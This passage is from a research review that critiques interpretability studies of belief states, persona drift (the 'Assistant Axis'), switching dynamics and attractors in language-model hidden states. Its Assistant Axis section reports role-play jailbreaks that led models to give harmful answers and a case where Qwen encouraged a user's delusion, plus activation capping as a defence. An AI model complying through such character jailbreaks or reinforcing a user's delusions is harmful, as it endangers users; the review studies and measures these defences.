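Ehrlich and colleagues inserted a belief about one agent, taken from a different sequence, into that agent's subspace. The output moved about 98% of the way to the Bayesian prediction for the new combination of beliefs, and intermediate mixtures gave intermediate predictions. This supports the claim that the network can use each belief separately, although the method did not work for every process they tried. Abdullah X replaced a hidden state with the average for one of the four unseen states. In the clearest case, the divergence between the output and that state's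 token probabilities fell from 0.79 to 0.32, whereas using the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.94. The choice of state mattered less as the tokens became less informative.

In all three studies, the researchers judged an intervention by the next-token probabilities. A stricter test is whether later tokens also follow from the inserted belief. A one-layer transformer like those Piotrowski and colleagues studied would fail this test, because attention would compute the next belief from the original tokens without using the inserted one. Shai and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had shown that the network represents beliefs but had not tested whether it updates them, and these interventions leave that question open.

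### When nobody knows the process

All these predictions depend on knowing the process that generated the data, and nobody knows the process behind natural language. In principle, a hidden Markov model can generate any collection of text if allowed infinitely many states, but this doesn't identify the states. Even if the states were known, calculating the beliefs would be intractable. Shai and colleagues expect a full belief about natural language to have more dimensions than a network's hidden state, so the network would have to compress it, and their theory doesn't yet specify how. A modeller can propose a narrower belief, such as the probability that an assistant is playing a certain persona, but then has to guess what the unseen variable is.

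Jerpelea (2026) partly solved the problem in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. He had Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, write 400,000 short documents. At every token, he steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. The direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. The text looked ordinary, but Jerpelea knew the steered model's token probabilities for every direction, so he could calculate the ideal belief about which one was active. He then trained a new network with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

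A linear probe recovered the beliefs from this network with an R² of 0.49. The probe identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. But when Jerpelea trained another network on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving round the ring, a probe on the same documents still reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising the effect of each direction on the text. The remaining 0.08 probably comes from learning how the directions follow one another, because the two networks did equally well before the first switch in each document. Jerpelea did not test whether either network used the beliefs.

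The experiment brings the method closer to real text, but only for a variable the experimenter put there. The same limitation applies when researchers give pretrained language models sequences from a hidden Markov model, as in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), because they still choose the process whose states they look for.

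## Do the insides of large language models bear out the behavioural models?

Researchers can't calculate the correct state for ordinary text, so some have found a variable in the hidden states of pretrained models and tracked it through the text. Others have given these models artificial data for which they could calculate the best prediction. We can compare these studies by what the researchers predicted from behaviour, what they measured inside the network, and whether they altered the measured quantity to see how the output changed.

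### Building the Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, but they can play many other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that tracks how far a model has moved from this default. They call this movement persona drift and studied it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They chose 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, and another language model removed the answers that didn't express the role. Lu and colleagues then averaged the middle-layer hidden states over all the tokens of the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. They did the same for answers in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

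v = (average for the default Assistant) − (average over all fully played roles)

A hidden state's projection on v is its component in that direction. A high projection means the model is close to its default character, and a low one means it is closer to the other roles.

The axis largely coincides with the main direction along which the role vectors differ. In all three models, this direction ran from evaluators, reviewers or similar roles to figures such as bards or tricksters. Together, however, all the directions that distinguish roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in hidden states during ordinary chats, so most of what the network encodes lies in other directions.

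When Lu and colleagues added a vector along the axis to push the models away from the Assistant, the models more often claimed to be a person or some other being. With a strong push, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose, much like the prose late in some dialogues between two copies of a model.

### Why some conversations drift

Lu and colleagues tracked Qwen's position on the axis during 100 conversations in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy and the philosophy of AI. GPT-5 played the user, and each conversation had up to 15 turns. Qwen stayed close to its default when it helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy and philosophy. The results were similar for the other two models, and for all three when a different model played the user.

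The messages that users send in each domain probably explain the difference. Projections were high after users requested a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit. They were low after users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, requested a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress. The second kind of message is much more common in philosophy and therapy conversations than in coding conversations.

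Lu and colleagues also embedded each user message and used the embedding to predict the projection of the next reply, with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77. This is encouraging for behavioural modelling, because the text alone predicts more than half of the variance in an internal variable. Some of the accuracy probably comes from telling the domains apart, since a question about database errors is enough to predict a high projection.

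The same vectors were much worse at predicting how the projection changed from one reply to the next, with an R² of 0.10. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and not on where the model was before. But their regression left out the previous position, so it can't separate the two influences.

Suppose a persona has no memory, and its projection depends only on the latest message, which explains 65% of the variance, and on independent noise. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would explain about 33% of the variance in the change in the projection. If the contributions of successive messages to the projection had a correlation of 0.56, which is plausible within one conversation, the latest message would explain 10%. A persona without memory therefore fits the results, though one with some inertia might fit them too. Adding the previous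 projection to the regression would help distinguish them.

### Holding the activations in place

Lu and colleagues also prevented the drift by a method they call activation capping. At selected layers, they replaced each hidden state h according to the rule

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v has length 1 and τ is the lowest projection they allowed. If τ is 6 and the projection is 4, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and the projection becomes 6. If the projection is already 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

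They tested this on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to these prompts 65% to 89% of the time. Capping Qwen and Llama reduced the rate by nearly 60% without lowering their scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping worked best when applied to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ close to the average projection of normal Assistant answers. Lu and colleagues chose these settings by comparing many on the same evaluations, so the measured improvement may be somewhat too large.

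They then replayed conversations that had gone badly. In one, a user became convinced that they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen, and Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. With capping, Qwen gave more measured answers and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. The replay kept the user's messages fixed, including those written in response to the original answers, so it tests how Qwen responds to a given conversation, but not whether capping would stop two speakers from leading each other astray.

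These interventions are good evidence that the axis influences behaviour, but the projection alone is not enough to serve as the state of a behavioural model. In a further experiment, models answered one question in a role and were then asked a harmful one. The projection of the first answer correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second answers, so it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate. For example, the angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

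### Switching between linear rules

The Assistant Axis gives a position for each reply but no rule for predicting the next one. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted such a rule to the hidden states of models that write out their reasoning. Each time step is one sentence, and the state h is the final layer's hidden state at the end of that sentence.

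They used a switching linear dynamical system, which combines this continuous state with a discrete regime Z. The regime changes at random, and each regime has its own linear rule:

P(Zₜ₊₁ = j | Zₜ = i) = Tᵢⱼ
hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + V(M Vᵀhₜ + b) + noise

The matrix V picks out 40 directions in the hidden states. The matrix M, the offset b and the size of the noise depend on the current regime.

Suppose, in one dimension, that one regime moves h to 0.9h + 1 and another moves it to 0.5h. From h = 4, the next value is 4.6 in the first regime and 2 in the second. If the regimes are equally common, a single linear rule fitted to both predicts the average, 3.3, and is wrong by 1.3 either way. Someone who can infer the regime from the earlier states will predict better.

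Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 40,000 transitions between sentences from eight models, leaving out those in which the hidden state hardly changed. They chose a system with four regimes. On held-out reasoning, it predicted the next hidden state with an R² of about 0.68, compared with 0.51 for a single linear rule.

In their comparison with simplified versions, the full system has a different score, 0.74. A version with one regime and the same 40 directions scored 0.58, so switching between regimes seems to improve the score beyond what the choice of directions achieves. A version that only added a fixed step for each regime scored 0.35. Predicting no change would probably do no better, so the rules capture real movement.

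The advantage of switching may not come from distinct phases of reasoning, though. The estimated regime depends on earlier hidden states, so the switching system uses more history than the single rule. A linear rule that used the last two or three states would be a fairer comparison. Carson and Reisizadeh also estimated the regimes with the forward–backward algorithm, whose backward pass uses later states. Their formula conditions only on the past, but if they ran the algorithm over complete trajectories, the predictions used some of the information they were meant to predict.

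A system fitted to Llama-2-70B's solutions to school maths problems scored 0.73 on other solutions of the same kind and 0.65 on Llama's answers to different questions. It scored 0.48 on Mistral-7B's maths solutions, but this score is hard to interpret because each network's hidden states have their own axes.

### What the switching model leaves untested

Carson and Reisizadeh fitted the switching system to hidden states, so it is not a behavioural model. They did not train it to predict the answers to the benchmark questions, nor did they alter the hidden states to see whether the text would follow the fitted rules. Their main result is evidence that a fairly simple rule can describe how hidden states move from sentence to sentence. To test a behavioural model, they would have to infer the regimes from the text alone and check whether those regimes predict the hidden states.

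It is also unclear how much the 40 directions affect the output. They contain about half of the variance in the hidden states, but a direction with little variance can affect the output more than one with a lot. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a better criterion, the effect on next-token probabilities. They kept only the directions with the most variation after each of GPT-2's 24 layers and measured how the probabilities changed. With 256 of the 1,024 directions, the KL divergence from the original output was about a tenth of the divergence between outputs for unrelated prompts. They tracked hidden states from layer to layer, but the same test would work for directions chosen by tracking hidden states from sentence to sentence.

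A case study by Carson and Reisizadeh comes closer to behaviour. They slipped misinformation into the written reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, and regularly asked the model whether the false claim was true. The belief score was

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

A system with three regimes predicted whether the score would end above 0.5 after 50 steps, with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. The published accuracies of simpler models differ between the text (62% to 78%) and a table (52% to 68%).

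The most useful comparison would be with a forecast based only on behaviour. Because the scores tended either to stay near 0 or to jump close to 1, a simple forecast is that the score will stay on the same side of 0.5. If the switching system beat this forecast at an early step, the hidden states would contain a warning not yet visible in the model's answers.

### Which algorithm do the outputs resemble?

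Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, first studied language models' outputs, then used the results to decide what to look for inside the models. They gave 12 pretrained language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. Each process had four hidden states and an alphabet of two, four or eight symbols. The processes also differed in how randomly the states changed and how clearly the symbols revealed them. The language models had to work out each process's regularities from the sequence alone.

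Dai and colleagues compared the models' next-symbol probabilities with those of an ideal predictor that knew the process and with several algorithms that had to learn it:

| Algorithm | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Bigram | Counts what has followed the latest symbol so far |
| Baum–Welch | Repeatedly adjusts the tables of a hidden Markov model to fit the sequence, then calculates a belief |
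| Spectral | Builds a rule for updating a belief from counts of single symbols, pairs and triples |
| Linear n-gram | Adds a separate contribution from each of the last n symbols |
| Nonlinear n-gram | Uses the exact combination of the last n symbols |

The nonlinear n-gram method needs far more weights than the linear one. With four symbols and n = 4, the linear method needs 64 weights, because each of the four recent positions can hold any of four symbols and contributes to four scores. The nonlinear method needs 1,024, because each of the 256 possible combinations of symbols contributes to four scores.

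The language models' predictions generally approached the ideal ones as the sequence grew. No algorithm matched the language models' predictions in every setting. Dai and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch because it predicted well from short sequences, while the language models improved more gradually. They kept the spectral and n-gram methods as candidates.

They examined two settings in more detail. In the slow setting, hidden states tended to persist and the symbols were unreliable clues to them. The language model's predictions converged to those of the linear n-gram method within 64 symbols, while the bigram and spectral methods lagged even after 4,096. In the fast setting, hidden states changed often, but the latest symbol nearly identified the current state. All three methods came close to the ideal predictor within 1,024 symbols, so the outputs could not be used to distinguish between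 them.

The slow setting is more informative because old information decays more slowly there. The influence of a hidden state on later ones is multiplied by 0.9 at each step in the slow setting and by 0.5 in the fast one. After four steps, 66% of it remains in the slow setting but only 6% in the fast one. A predictor that uses only the latest symbol therefore loses much more in the slow setting.

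### Swapping the algorithm's state

For the internal tests, Dai and colleagues used Qwen-3-1.7B. In each layer, they kept the directions with the most variation (eight in the main comparison) and fitted a linear probe to recover each algorithm's state. They then took 1,024 pairs of sequences that led to different states. While the network processed one sequence, they replaced all or part of the hidden state at the final position with information from the other. The most specific replacement made the smallest change needed for the probe to output the other sequence's state.

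They scored each replacement by comparing the network's output with the probabilities the algorithm would give in the new state. This test is demanding because the algorithm predicts both the size and the direction of the effect.

Replacements based on the ideal belief changed the output as predicted in both settings. In the slow setting, however, even replacing the complete hidden state in the first few layers did not work, although a probe could already decode the belief there. One plausible reason is that the replacement changed only the final position. Later layers could still attend to the original sequence at earlier positions and recompute the belief from it, as Piotrowski and colleagues found in small networks.

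The probe could also read the bigram prediction in both settings. Replacing that prediction had almost no effect in the slow setting, but in the fast setting it worked nearly as well as replacing the ideal belief. Of the candidate algorithms, the linear n-gram method with n = 4 gave the most successful replacements overall. Dai and colleagues conclude that the network uses an approximation based on a limited window of recent symbols, even when a longer memory would give better predictions.

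This conclusion is stronger than the swaps justify. They replaced the n-gram "state", which is the set of scores the method gives to possible next symbols. Any network that predicts well has to compute such scores, whichever algorithm it uses. Swapping the method's learned weights would be more revealing, because they determine what the algorithm does with new symbols. A probe could partly recover these weights from the hidden states, but the main swaps did not replace them.

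The scoring also favours algorithms that already match the outputs. Even if a swap makes the network respond exactly as it would have to the second sequence, it scores poorly when the bigram method gives different probabilities for that sequence. The link that Dai and colleagues report between successful swaps and good behavioural fit is therefore partly built into the measure. The same problem affects their result for OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these processes poorly. Its probe worked well, but all the swaps failed, including replacements of the complete hidden state. In the last layer, such a replacement gives the network's own prediction for the second sequence, so its failure there reflects a bad prediction, not an unused belief. A fairer score would compare the network's output after each swap with its output when it reads the second sequence.

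Dai and colleagues also trained a small single-layer transformer on one hidden Markov model. It attended mostly to recent symbols, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. This is better evidence about how the computation works because it concerns the weights themselves. But the small network could learn one process during training, while the pretrained models had to infer each process from context.

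### Attractors across layers

Other researchers look for attractors in the hidden states. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds, including Harry Potter and Star Wars. The prompts had few words in common, but by layer 24 the hidden states had formed a separate cluster for each world. Prompts about programming languages formed clusters at layer 19, and prompts about books at layer 18.

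They call these clusters attractors and estimate each one as the average hidden state of its prompts. The average seems to represent the concept. When they converted the average for Harry Potter into tokens, the most likely ones included "wizard" and "Hogwarts".

A cluster alone is not an attractor in the strict sense. Each layer of a transformer has different weights, so the network doesn't apply one rule repeatedly, and a hidden state at layer 24 goes on to layer 25 instead of staying where it is. Chytas and Singh address this by approximating all the layers up to the cluster with a single rule applied several times:

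h ← Mh + t

They require M to be a contraction, meaning each step brings any two points closer together. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and every starting point converges to it, as in the linear drift recurrence with a multiplier of 0.6.

The fixed point therefore follows from the requirement and is not a discovery about the network. A contraction can also fit any tight cluster, because setting M to zero and t to the cluster's average makes the rule send every prompt to that average in one step. To show that the layers behave like a contraction, Chytas and Singh would have to disturb a hidden state at an early layer and find that the difference between the disturbed and original states shrinks as they approach the cluster.

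In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured this in two other models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. They slightly changed the vector of one token. The resulting difference grew quickly over the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and shrank only in the last layers. Small changes to a token are not the same as the differences between two prompts about one subject, and Llama might behave differently. Still, the result makes it doubtful that layers generally act as contractions.

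The averages remain useful for steering. In a task of rewriting toxic sentences, Chytas and Singh subtracted the average for toxic text at layer 16, which lowered a toxicity score from 72 to 38. A measure of overlap with reference texts also fell, from 73 to 61, so the wording changed too. When they added the average for a programming language, the model translated code into that language without being told to. The averages could have these effects without being attractors, as long as they are directions that influence the output.

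Lu and colleagues also use the term "attractor" loosely. After a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of illegal financial information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought its projection back into the normal range. Qwen then refused a request about fake passports in half of the repeated runs. They describe this as an Assistant attractor, but the questions themselves may have caused the return, since such questions keep the projection high anyway. A stricter test would follow the jailbreak with messages that don't have this effect.

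### Does reasoning text behave chaotically?

In semiotic physics, text is chaotic if the Lyapunov exponent λ is positive, so that a small distance between two trajectories grows exponentially:

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) exp(λt)

Jaca and colleagues tried to estimate λ for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. They added tiny random changes to the vectors of a prompt's tokens and generated text with greedy decoding, so that sampling could not cause differences. In about 90% of pairs of runs, both runs produced the same tokens for a while, and the distance between their hidden states often shrank during that stretch, which gave a negative exponent. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped to its maximum.

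Jaca and colleagues could not find a reliable overall exponent because of the jumps. They still regard the results as signatures of chaos, because a tiny change eventually has a large effect while the hidden states stay bounded. They also found that the hidden states in the last layer occupied far fewer dimensions than random vectors would, but they warn against treating their estimate of this number as the exact dimension of an attractor.

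Near-ties between tokens could produce the same jumps without exponential growth. Under greedy decoding, a small disturbance changes the text only if the gap between the two highest logits is smaller than the disturbance's effect on that gap. If this happens at one token in 200, two runs will diverge after about 200 tokens on average.

The two explanations predict different effects of shrinking the disturbance. With exponential growth, the distance reaches a given size c after ln(c/δ(0))/λ steps, so halving the disturbance adds ln 2/λ steps, or about 14 tokens at λ = 0.05. With near-ties, halving the disturbance makes ties that are close enough to matter about half as common, which doubles the average wait from 200 to 400 tokens. Researchers could test this with a range of disturbances, as long as these are large enough not to be rounded away.

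Strictly speaking, a deterministic program with a limited context window also cannot be chaotic. The number of possible contexts is finite, so greedy decoding must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat itself for ever. This might take far longer than anyone could observe, so "chaotic" may still be a fair description of shorter texts, but only if small differences grow exponentially over the length of those texts.

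Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back the network could attend. With a window of one token, the runs never diverged. With a very short window they diverged almost at once, and with a long one they diverged after a delay. With an intermediate window they often stayed together, because identical new tokens filled the window before any token differed, and the altered prompt dropped out. This confirms that attention carries the disturbance forward, as we would expect from the architecture, since only attention moves information between positions.

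They found that the distance between single hidden states was a noisy measure of difference in meaning, and that averaging over several tokens worked better. Other models that rely on one hidden state, such as the switching system, may therefore leave out part of what determines the next sentence.

### What a sound test needs

The studies differ most in what they tried to predict and what they changed:

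| Study | Predicted from text or outputs | Measured inside | Changed inside | Forecast of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Position on the axis after a message | Position on the axis | Hidden states pushed or capped along the axis | Direction only |
| Carson and Reisizadeh | Nothing from text alone | Next sentence's hidden state | Nothing | None |
| Dai and colleagues | Next-symbol probabilities | Each algorithm's state | States swapped between sequences | Full set of probabilities |
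| Chytas and Singh | Nothing in advance | Clusters of prompts | Averages added or subtracted | Direction only |
| Jaca and colleagues | Nothing in advance | Distance between runs | Prompt vectors and attention window | None |

A sound test of a behavioural model should compare the effect of a push in the chosen direction with the effects of equally large pushes in many random directions. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network's output, and disrupted text may score as less toxic or less harmful. If the chosen direction were no different from a random one, it would have only a 1% chance of having a larger effect than all of 99 random directions.

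Random directions are a weak control, however. In a hidden state with 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given direction, so it hardly affects whatever the network is using. For the Assistant Axis, a harder control would be to shuffle the labels that mark answers as default or role-playing, compute an axis from the shuffled groups, and scale it to the length of the original axis. This keeps the control within the directions in which real answers vary.

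Researchers should also specify the prediction before they examine the hidden states. A search through a network's many layers and positions will often turn up something that seems to match. If 28 layers gave independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match would be 76%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but the problem remains. Dai and colleagues reduced it by narrowing the list of algorithms before they fitted any probes.

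Finally, the behavioural model should predict how much an intervention will change the output. The belief dynamics model does this for steering by giving the change in log odds at each steering strength. For persona drift, researchers could first measure how the rate of harmful answers varies with the projection in unaltered conversations. If each unit of movement towards the Assistant lowers the log odds of a harmful answer by 0.5, and capping raises the projection by 2 units, a rate of 50% should fall to 27%. If the rate hardly falls, the projection accompanies harmful answers without causing them. If it falls to 5%, capping must also change something the model omits.
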